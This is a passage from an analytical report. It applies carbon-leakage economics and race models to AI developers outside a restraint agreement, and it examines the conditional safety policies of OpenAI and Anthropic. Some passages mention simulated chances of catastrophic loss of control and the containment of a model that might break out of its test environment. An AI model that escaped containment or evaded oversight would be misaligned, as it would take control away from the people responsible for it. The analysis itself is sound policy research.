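- Steel or cement from one country is a perfect replacement for the same product from another. Most models treat them as different goods, so buyers switch only partly.
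- Larger plants have lower unit costs, so an outside producer that gains customers becomes cheaper still.
- A few large firms compete strategically, each taking its rivals' reactions into account.

The IPCC considers such high rates unlikely. Energy-intensive traded goods account for only 15–20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Suppose members emit 100 units, including 20 from these sectors, and cut their total by 20. Leakage of 130% would mean 26 additional units abroad. If relocation alone caused this increase, and plants outside the coalition emitted 50% more per unit of output, the production behind more than 17 of the 20 units would have to move. Governments usually exempt or protect these sectors before that happens, and transport costs and product variety also favour local producers. Babiker's range is more relevant to an agreement that covers only activities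 that can move easily and whose products are interchangeable.

The newest meta-analysis, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), gives a higher average than the forum did. Simulated rates in its 25 studies range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Some of these studies model a single sector or a regional scheme such as California's, where electricity can come from neighboring states. General equilibrium models produce rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, though earlier reviews found the opposite. The 27% mean is therefore a poor default for a broad international agreement.

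Coverage has a clearer effect. The estimated leakage rate is 4.7 percentage points lower when a scheme covers an additional 10% of world emissions. Leakage also depends on which countries join, and Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort. Border charges and output subsidies lower the rate by about 9 percentage points, while the carbon price has almost no effect. More than 46% of the variation comes from differences between studies, so these averages are only a rough guide to any particular agreement.

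### What happened after Europe priced carbon

Since 2005, the EU emissions trading system has required power plants and energy-intensive factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Researchers can look for leakage by comparing firms or goods the system covers with those it doesn't.

Two well-known studies of the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) found no evidence of leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) used emissions that 1,122 companies, 261 of them covered by the system, reported by region between 2007 and 2014. These companies already had sites in several countries and could have shifted production easily, but the study found no sign that the system had moved their emissions out of Europe. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019)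 examined the value and carbon content of traded goods and found no evidence that the cost of permits had led to leakage.

Results from later data differ. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) follows the imports of French manufacturers up to 2019 and compares inputs that the system covers, such as steel and cement, with other inputs from the same countries. Relative to those other inputs, the share of covered imports that came from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points, from 29.7% to 34%.

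The effect became statistically significant only from 2013. Coster and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence of leakage in data for 2004–2011, when the system wasn't yet binding. Vulnerable industries also received generous free permits in those years. *Trade flows, carbon leakage and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi, 2024) likewise finds some leakage in newer trade data. The earlier results are good evidence that a weak policy causes little leakage, but they don't show how much a strict one would cause.

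The 4.3 points measure a change in where firms buy. Turning them into a leakage rate also requires the emissions per tonne of the outside plants and the cut in members' emissions. Suppose the shift moves 1 million tonnes of steel production to outside plants that emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, while the policy cuts members' emissions by 10 million tonnes. Leakage would then be 20%, provided that the outside plants produced more steel rather than redirecting it from other customers. Coster and colleagues study one country and warn against drawing conclusions about global emissions from it.

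These comparisons also miss anything that affects both groups equally. If the EU's policy makes oil cheaper for covered and uncovered producers alike, the difference between them stays the same. A study can therefore correctly find no leakage through trade even when leakage through fuel prices is 10%.

Chen and colleagues pool the after-the-fact studies and find no significant effect on international trade or on emissions transferred within firms, but they do find that firms invest more outside the regulated areas. New plants take years to build and run for decades, so a study that measures only current emissions may miss part of the response.

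The EU's border charge became payable in January 2026. From October 2023 until then, importers only had to report emissions. Vriz, Taschini and colleagues (2026), in *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade*, matched the export records of Indian steel firms with estimates of their emissions. During the reporting phase, high-emission firms cut their exports to the EU, while low-emission firms maintained theirs. This suggests that exporters reacted before they faced any charge. But Indian emissions may not have fallen, because the high-emission firms may have sold their steel elsewhere.

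No published estimate seems to use trade data from 2026 yet, so evidence on the charge's full effect comes from simulations. In the simulation by Coster and colleagues, a carbon price of €100 a tonne reduces the emissions embodied in French firms' inputs by 0.42%. Adding an equal border charge reverses the leakage and increases the reduction to 3.07%. However, the charge applies only to imports. The Brussels think tank Bruegel points out that it doesn't help European firms compete in export markets, so some leakage could continue there.

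### When governments tighten their rules together

A third group of studies tests whether environmental standards in one country or region move with those elsewhere. Some find a positive correlation, as strategic complements would produce, but Finus and colleagues attribute such correlations mainly to political pressure from neighbours, the spread of technology, and trade. Many of the studies also concern problems other than climate change.

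A common shock can produce a positive correlation between countries' restraint even when their choices are substitutes, meaning that their reaction functions slope down. Suppose two countries each withdraw 0.2 units of restraint for every unit the other adds. A heatwave then alarms voters in both, so each government would add 12 units if the other did nothing. Each ends up adding 10, because it withdraws 2 in response to the other's 10.

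To measure the response, an analyst needs something that changes one country's restraint without otherwise affecting the other's. Suppose an unrelated scandal brings a green party to power in one of the two countries, and that country adds 5 units of restraint. If the other country then withdraws 1 unit, the slope of its response is −0.2. A time lag alone cannot distinguish a response from a shock common to both countries, because the same shock may reach one government a year later.

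The effects of technology and trade need to be checked separately. If members' restraint led to a cheaper filter and outsiders adopted it, the fall in outsiders' emissions counts towards negative leakage, even if their reaction function still slopes down. If outsiders would have adopted the filter anyway, that fall belongs in the baseline. Studies of standards are also limited because an outsider can tighten its policy and still emit more, as Eichner and Pethig's tax example shows.

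### When members' terms change the response

An outsider's response also depends on how members treat those who stay out. *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) lists encouraging other countries to tax carbon as one of the motives for border charges. Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford test this idea by letting outsiders choose their own policies.

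The members in their game are the industrialised countries with Kyoto targets, except Russia. They first decide whether to impose carbon tariffs, which are import duties based on the carbon emitted in making the goods. Each of six outside countries or regions can then do nothing or cut its emissions by the same percentage as the members. If the members impose tariffs, cutting emissions exempts an outsider from them, and each outsider has a third option, which is to retaliate with its own tariffs. The economic model calculates every party's payoff for more than 700 combinations of choices.

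Without tariffs, all six outsiders do nothing. With tariffs, China and Russia cut their emissions by 13.6% and the other four retaliate. The worldwide cost of reaching the same emissions target falls from 0.41% of welfare to 0.19%. Almost all of this saving comes from China's and Russia's response, since the tariffs would lower the cost only to 0.39% if no country changed its policy because of them.

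China would prefer no tariffs, because it loses 0.16% of its welfare when members cut emissions without using them and 0.25% when members use them and China cuts its emissions too. But once the tariffs are in place, China would lose 0.08 points more by doing nothing than by cutting, and 0.06 points more by retaliating. Russia's cooperation is much less secure, because it would lose only 0.01 points more under either alternative. If retaliatory tariffs can raise twice as much revenue, Russia retaliates, while China still cuts its emissions.

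The outsiders' combined emissions fall by 5.7% instead of rising by 1.8%, which is a leakage rate of about −47% by this report's definition. World emissions are no lower, however, because the game holds them constant by having members cut less when outsiders cut more. Members offset all of the outsiders' restraint, which is more than any party in Hoel's model would choose to offset. Holding world emissions constant also makes cooperation more attractive to China, whose export markets do better when members have less to cut.

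In another version, the members cut their emissions by 20% whatever the outsiders do. China, Russia and India then cooperate, but only if members ask for cuts of no more than 10%. Members cannot credibly threaten tariffs to get larger cuts, because their own gain from using the tariffs has almost disappeared by that point.

### From a leakage estimate to a reaction function

A reaction function describes what outsiders choose in response to the members' choices. Finus and colleagues looked for estimates of its slope in economic climate models and found none. They argue that simulated leakage rates aren't a useful proxy for that slope, because simulations typically assume that only the members change their policy.

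| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated leakage with outsiders' policies fixed | The size of the price and relocation effects, and which sectors or outsiders cause most of them | Whether outside governments would tighten or loosen their policies |
| Comparisons before and after a policy | Whether trade, production or investment moved, and when | Total leakage, or the effect of a much stricter policy |
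| Correlations between governments' policies | Which countries move together and deserve closer study | The direction of the response, unless something changed only one country's restraint |

An analyst can use a simulated rate as one input to the formula (S − f)/(1 + S) from the section on prices and technology. Suppose the simulated rate is 12% and the outsiders' sum of g/c ratios, *S*, is 0.25. The simulated increase enters as *f* = −0.12, so total leakage is 0.37/1.25, or about 30%. If outsiders give no weight to the harm, *S* is zero and leakage stays at 12%.

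The simulation gives no information about *S*, which has to be estimated from separate evidence on how outsiders value restraint and what it costs them. The 12% figure also depends on outsiders' emissions being free to rise. If half of that 12% comes from countries with binding caps, *f* is only −0.06 and total leakage is about 25%.

Treating the 12% as a slope would also distort a forecast of who joins. The modellers did not let outside governments choose how to respond, so the simulation would produce 12% whether those governments would have ignored the harm completely or matched the members' cuts.

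## Working out the incentives of AI developers outside an agreement

An AI developer outside a restraint agreement makes at least three choices that matter for safety: how fast to advance its capability research, how much effort to put into making its systems safe, and when to release them. A slowdown by members can affect each choice differently. For example, an outsider might do no more research than before but release its next system earlier. A leakage rate calculated from research alone would leave out the earlier release, so an analyst has to assess all three choices.

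Hoel's formula is a poor guide to research speed because the countries in his model share a harm but don't compete with each other. AI developers also compete for customers, investment and perhaps military power, and one developer's gains may come at the others' expense.

### Racing for a prize

Economists model this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which more effort raises a competitor's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose winning is worth *V* to an outsider, the outsider spends *x* on research, and its rivals together spend *y*. In the simplest version, its chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so its expected payoff is

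V × x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the chance of winning by y/(x + y)². The outsider keeps adding effort until Vy/(x + y)² = 1, which gives its reaction function:

x = √(Vy) − y

The outsider stays out of the race if its rivals spend *V* or more. The table shows the outsider's best reply when *V* is 100 and the members are its only rivals.

| Members' effort | Outsider's best reply |
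|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 |

If the members cut their effort from 36 to 25, the outsider raises its own from 24 to 25, a leakage rate of 9%. If they cut from 25 to 4, the same outsider, with the same prize, lowers its effort from 25 to 16, a leakage rate of −43%.

While the outsider is behind, a cut by the members raises the return on each unit of its effort. Once it is ahead, it will probably win anyway, and further effort adds little. The outsider spends the most when the members spend *V*/4, and at that point it spends the same amount as they do. An outsider that spends less than the members speeds up after a small cut, and one that spends more than they do slows down. A cut can also draw in a developer that had stayed out. If the members reduce their spending from 100 to 64, the outsider's spending rises from 0 to 16, and leakage is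 44%.

The turning point depends on the outsider's own prize, *V*. If *V* is 400, the outsider would spend 84 when the members spend 36, and 75 if they cut their spending to 25. An analyst who knows only how much the members will cut can't tell whether the outsider will spend more or less in response.

In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) found that a competitor able to commit to its effort in advance chooses more effort than it would under simultaneous moves if it is the favourite, and less if it is the underdog. For example, suppose winning is worth 150 to the members and 100 to the outsider. With simultaneous moves, they spend 36 and 24. If the members can commit first, they do best by spending 56, because the outsider then cuts its spending to 19.

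A restraint agreement among the leading developers requires them to do the opposite. Cutting to 25 would lower their contest payoff from 54 to 50, and cutting to 4 would lower it to 26. The gain in safety has to be worth at least as much to them as the payoff they lose.

An outsider that is behind has the opposite interest. If it could commit first, it would cut its effort from 24 to about 17. The members would respond by cutting theirs from 36 to 33, and both sides would be better off. Eisenack and Kähler's climate model shows the same pattern, and the country that moves first there is the one whose reaction function slopes down. So it may be worth asking a weaker developer to announce restraint before the members do, if it has a credible way to bind itself.

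Some laboratory evidence suggests that people play contests roughly this way. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) found that favourites who moved first committed to extra effort, and that underdogs often chose the best reply. But behaviour matched the theory only in part, and an experiment with small prizes is very different from a decision about a data centre.

### More than one outsider

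The fall in effort after a deep cut depends on there being only one outsider. With two identical outsiders and a prize of 100, each still competes with the other when the members withdraw. The outsiders' combined effort rises from 38 when the members spend 36 to 43 when the members spend 25, and to 50 when the members spend 4. In this contest, two or more identical outsiders never reduce their combined effort when members cut theirs.

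An analyst should check whether the strongest outsider would still have a close rival outside the agreement before concluding from the curve for a single outsider that a deep enough agreement would slow everyone down.

The contest also leaves out everything a developer earns from research without winning. Suppose customers pay enough to justify 20 units of effort whatever the rivals do. After the members cut their effort to 4, the outsider would put in 20 units rather than 16.

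The prize and the cost of effort may also change. If effort costs *k* per unit instead of 1, the reaction function becomes √(Vy/k) − y, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the prize. *V*/*k* would have to rise from 100 to about 210 for the outsider to stay at 25 after the members cut from 25 to 4. After a shallow cut, a much smaller rise in *V*/*k* is enough to produce strong leakage. If the cut from 36 to 25 also made research 20% cheaper, the outsider would raise its effort from 24 to 31, and leakage would be 63% instead of 9%.

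### How careful the outsider is

Effort costs money in the contest, whereas in the race modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), going faster raises the chance of disaster. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

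Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team holds back only if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is larger than 1.

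With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If the gap narrows to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25. What happens when members slow their research therefore depends on who is in front. If the members lead, slowing down brings the outsider closer and makes the race more dangerous, but if the outsider leads, its lead grows and it can be more careful.

An agreement could instead commit the members to a higher safety level. The table shows the outsider's best reply when the members are ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 0.8.

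| Members' safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Members | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | Outsider | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | Outsider | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.0 | Outsider | 0.6 | 40% |

Once the outsider decides to overtake, it only has to undercut the members' safety level by the size of the gap. Its own safety level therefore rises one for one with theirs, which makes safety levels strategic complements in this range. But a modest commitment still raises the chance of disaster, because the less careful outsider wins the race. Only a commitment above 0.9 makes the world safer than no commitment, and even then the members lose the race.

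The number of teams also affects safety. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity, and *μ* measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. With *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, five teams each choose 0.4. If three of them merge into one project, three teams remain and each chooses 0.67, so the merger makes the outsiders more careful. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams can instead make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. This is because a team with low capability, which takes the most risk, is then less likely to win.

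In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome. Its *decisiveness* parameter measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful. The danger usually grows as decisiveness rises.

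This affects how much members should publish about their own progress. An outsider has less reason to cut corners if it learns that it is far behind, and more if it learns that it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low, but can be more dangerous when it is high. Inspections that reveal members' capabilities could therefore make outsiders less likely to cut corners early in a technology's development and more likely to do so near the end.

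In another version of the race model, the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and all of them invest less in safety. This version probably fits AI better than one in which only the winner's system is dangerous, since several developers can run powerful models at once.

### When to release

A developer may release a system early because it fears that someone else will release first. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates Tan's model of this. Two developers each decide when to release a system worth *V*. Release costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. An unsafe release causes a loss of *D* to each developer, whichever one released the system. If the release is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader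 gets the rest.

For example, suppose *V* = 3, *I* = 1, *S* = 0.2, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 10. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.08, and the follower's is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.52. Both lose, but the leader loses less, so each wants to release before the other. The possible damage doesn't restrain them, because each faces the same expected damage whether it leads or follows.

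If the members credibly promise not to release, the outsider can wait and get 0, which is better than the −1.08 it would get by releasing now. With these numbers, it waits until safety research has raised *π* to about 0.89, when the expected payoff from releasing rises above 0. The members' restraint removes the outsider's reason to hurry, so release dates are strategic complements.

A second outsider close behind would weaken this argument by restoring the reason to hurry. The argument also depends on the outsider taking the damage *D* into account. If it ignored *D*, releasing at once would be worth 0.92 to it, and the members' promise would not delay it at all.

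Catching up can also prompt a laggard to release. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard doesn't use one before it has caught up with the leader, if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. A pause that lets the laggard catch up removes that reason to wait. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. That conflicts with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger gap never makes the leader less careful. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how much the laggard would mind losing before claiming that a wide lead is safe.

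### Followers that learn from the leader

An outsider progresses through its own research and by learning from other developers' papers, released models, departing staff and stolen files. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a follower as advancing each month by its own research plus diffusion, which is a fixed share of the gap between it and the leader.

Suppose a follower is 100 points behind the leader. Each month it gains 2.5 points from its own research and, through diffusion, points equal to 10% of the gap, so at first it advances by 12.5 points a month. If the leader advances at the same speed, the gap stays at 100 points and the leader is 8 months ahead.

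If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down. It needs 16 months to catch up, twice the original lead. In the first year it gains 87 points instead of 150, while the leader gives up 150. The leakage rate measured in progress is −42%, although the follower has not changed its research effort.

The follower could respond by doing more research. If it doubled its own research, it would catch up in 11 months, but it would still make less progress over the year than before the halt. It would have to roughly quadruple its research to gain the full 150 points.

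A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 2.5 points a month in this example. But the gap still shrinks, which reduces how long the leader could later stop without being overtaken.

Gan calibrates the model to a follower six months behind, with a catch-up time of 12 months. The follower then closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and diffusion accounts for 81% of its initial progress. The 81% is derived from the lead and the catch-up time, not measured, and both of those are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the lead at four to eight months in August 2026. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months, and 58% if it is eight.

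The calibrated follower is also weak. It does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute (the chips and data centres that run AI research). In the next table, the lead is still six months, but the follower is stronger.

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
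| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

A laboratory that is nearly level with the members and learns nothing from them doesn't slow down when they stop. The −42% in the example applies only to a follower that gets most of its progress from others.

This also affects how to read evidence about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the best open model matches what the leader had six months ago, the current lead is six months, but catching up after a halt could take 4.4 months or 12, depending on how much of the open model's progress comes from the leader's work. Treating the lead as the catch-up time is safe only for developers that would progress just as fast alone.

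### When a domestic rule makes the world less safe

Gan also simulates the chance of a catastrophic AI failure or a loss of control while the follower races ahead. The simulation runs from the automation of AI engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the baseline, the danger ends when either country builds such systems.

The table compares some of the rules a leading country might adopt.

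| Rule for the leader's developers | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends with the first arrival | Chance if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research uses older models | 87% | 97% |
| Fixed 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

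The risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a limit. The rule on older models makes developers do research with a model that is some months old. Counting only the leader's systems, the ceiling reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule reduces it to 68%. Both policies raise the global chance of catastrophe because they delay the leader late in the period, when its systems are most powerful, and the follower then catches up having done less safety research.

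The increase depends on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger, for example because the winner can protect everyone. If both countries carry on to the end, the ceiling leaves the chance at 99% and the rule on older models lowers it slightly. The 97% therefore does not prove that risk ceilings backfire in general.

Halving diffusion, for instance by protecting research secrets better, extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause falls from 29% to 25%. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for 15.2 months, the chance falls to 18%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter has a smaller effect. Catch-up then takes 13.5 months, and the chance of catastrophe after the longest possible pause is 24%.

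Gan presents all these figures as illustrative. More importantly for estimating leakage, the simulations fix the follower's path in advance. The follower doesn't choose how much research to do, so it can't speed up because the leader has paused or slow down because it feels less threatened. The simulations show what a given follower would gain from a pause, but the analyst still has to predict how that follower would respond. Gan's estimate that an agreement remains supportable for 18.9 months concerns a different problem, in which two members might secretly break a pause they have both joined.

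Diffusion also gives members something to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*'s model, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. When the reward for being first is high, whether this works depends on the gap between them.

### Chips, staff and customers

Restraint by members may also free resources that outsiders want, depending on what the agreement limits. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If an agreement limits only capability research, members keep their chips and can use them for safety and customers instead. Outsiders get no additional chips, and they may lose customers to members that can now serve more people.

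Members would have a commercial reason to favour serving customers, but doing so would lose much of the pause's safety benefit. The simulated chance of catastrophe is 71% with a 12-month pause in which all compute goes to customers, compared with 29% when the research share goes to safety.

When an agreement limits how many chips members buy, other buyers can take some of the chips that members give up. The fuel-price formula, d/(s + d), gives that share, where *s* is the fall in chip production and *d* is the rise in other buyers' purchases when the price drops. In a shortage, manufacturers sell everything they can make, so *s* is close to zero and other buyers take nearly all of those chips. If manufacturers had spare capacity, they would mostly produce less instead.

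Not all of those buyers are AI developers. If members buy 20 fewer chips during a shortage and outside developers buy half of them, leakage in chips is 50%. It is lower if export controls or a lack of electricity stop outsiders from using the chips. Power is harder to transfer than chips because it is tied to a site, and an outsider gains only if it can rent or buy a member's data centre.

Researchers can move more easily. If members close capability projects, some of their staff may leave to continue the same work elsewhere, taking their knowledge with them. That adds to the outsider's own research and to diffusion. Members can reduce these departures by moving staff to safety research, although some may not want to switch.

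Customers bring in revenue, but they also use compute. Suppose an outsider has 100 chips and splits them evenly between research and customers. If it gains a fifth more customers and can't buy more chips, it has to move 10 chips from research to serve them. Its research slows at first and speeds up later, when the extra revenue has paid for new capacity. A rise in an outsider's market share soon after an agreement is therefore weak evidence that its research has sped up.

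*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on how people behave in such situations, drawn from 43 role-playing games in which teams represented governments and AI companies. All players tried to accumulate researchers, computing resources and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it, and the theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. The findings come from the facilitators' recollections of games they designed, so they are more useful for identifying possibilities to check than for estimating how often those possibilities would occur.

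### Fear of a rival

For governments, part of the prize is preventing a rival from winning. The prize, *V*, is the difference in value between winning and losing, so it falls if losing becomes less frightening. Members' restraint could make losing less frightening, particularly if it makes their systems less useful for an attack.

A small reduction in the outsider's prize can reverse the sign of leakage. In the first example, the members cut their effort from 36 to 25 and the outsider raised its effort from 24 to 25. If the same agreement also lowers the outsider's prize by 4%, the outsider's effort stays at 24. If the prize falls by 20%, the outsider cuts its effort to 20, and leakage is −39%.

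The prize could also rise, because a government that sees its rivals pause may think it now has a chance of a decisive lead. If that made the prize 20% larger, the outsider would increase its effort to about 30, and leakage would be 52%. A state-backed programme's response therefore depends heavily on whether its government mainly fears the members or mainly hopes to overtake them.

History suggests that fear of a rival is more likely to make people start a programme than reassurance is to make them stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. They also mention Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

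The missile race followed the same pattern. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. It kept building, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. By then, staff, contractors and budgets were in place, which created reasons to continue the programme that had little to do with the original fear. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to expect reassurance to have less effect once an outside programme is large.

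The missile case also shows that governments act on what they believe about a rival, so a cut that outsiders can't observe or don't trust won't make them feel safer. To reassure outsiders, members need to let them verify the restraint, which may reveal how close the outsiders are to the members.

### The signs for three kinds of outsider

The table applies these incentives to three outsiders. Each entry gives the effect of a slowdown by members if nothing else changes. The near-equal laboratory is a private company that does most of its own research. The follower is a company that learns mainly from the members. The state-backed programme is funded by a government that cares about military power.

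| Incentive | Near-equal laboratory | Follower that relies on diffusion | State-backed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the prize | Research changes little after a small cut and slows after a deep one, unless another outsider is close | Research speeds up, unless the cut is deep and no other outsider is close | Research speeds up if it spends less than the members, and slows if it spends more and has no other close rival |
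| Diffusion | Little effect | Progress slows | Progress slows if it depends on copied or stolen work |
| Chips and staff | Research speeds up if members release them | Research speeds up if it can afford them | Little effect if it has its own suppliers and staff |
| Customers | Research may slow at first, then speeds up | The same, if its products are good enough to attract members' customers | Little effect |
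| Fear of the members | Little effect, unless its government steps in | Little effect | Research slows if it trusts the restraint, but speeds up if it sees a chance to overtake |
| Safety effort | Rises if it is ahead, falls if it is just behind | Falls as it closes the gap | The same as for a company in its position, but lower when enmity is high |
| Release | Later, if it takes the damage into account and has no other close rival | Later, until it catches up | Later only if hostility is moderate and it takes the damage into account |

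## Checking those incentives against what AI developers have done

The signs in the table come from models, and the public record allows two checks on them. First, some developers have published policies that make their safeguards or pauses depend on what rivals do. Second, OpenAI stopped parts of its training more than once in 2026, which gave its rivals pauses to respond to.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

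When a developer writes "if our rivals do this, we will do that", it publishes part of its reaction function. Before inferring a slope from such a clause, an analyst should check which choice it covers, which direction rivals have to move before it applies, and whether the developer has promised a response or only reserved the right to make one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A system that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. These requirements apply whatever rivals do, so on their own they amount to a flat reaction function.

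A section headed "Marginal risk" says that if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements in that area. It would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

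Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's normal requirement is 8.

| Rival's safeguards | Lowest level the exception allows OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 6 | Just above 6 |
| 3 | Just above 3 |

When the rival's safeguards are below 8, OpenAI's would follow them one for one if it always went as low as the exception allows, and would stay at 8 if it never used the exception. The text is therefore compatible with any slope from 0 to 1 in that range, and safeguards are complements to the extent that OpenAI uses the exception.

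The exception covers rivals whose safeguards are too low, but it is often misread as also leading OpenAI to match rivals that raise theirs, as members of a restraint agreement do. If a rival raises its safeguards from 8 to 10, the exception gives OpenAI no reason to follow. But if an agreement lifts the rival from 3 to 6, the lowest level open to OpenAI also rises by 3.

OpenAI's reasoning reverses Hoel's assumption that a party's restraint is worth more when others do less. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected system would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". An attacker blocked by OpenAI's filters could use the rival's model instead. This is the case of convex benefits described earlier, in which the reaction function slopes upward.

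The argument is weaker for a model that might break out of its test environment. Containing such a model prevents the same damage no matter how careless rivals are, so a rival's weak containment gives OpenAI little reason to relax its own. Developers are therefore more likely to follow their rivals on protection against misuse than on containment.

OpenAI listed the exception in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* under "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, so the exception may not last.

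### Anthropic's move from a fixed promise to a conditional one

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a policy that implied a flat reaction function. It promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

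Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Some concern only "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Implied slope |
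|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Complements in speed |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary | Complements in safeguards, and in speed if the safeguards take time |
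| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Complements in safeguards only |

Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead is the clause closest to a reaction function for research speed. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival and counts any lead above two months as significant. If Anthropic halts and the rival keeps working at Anthropic's former speed, the lead falls to two months after four months, and the promise lapses. If the rival works at half that speed, the promise lasts eight months, so Anthropic delays longer when its rival is slower.

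This agrees with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader is more careful when its lead is larger. The model also predicts that a developer just behind may undercut the leader's safeguards. Neither company says it would do this, and OpenAI's exception rules out going below the rival's level. But a company that planned to undercut its rivals would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of a stated plan is only weak evidence that none exists.

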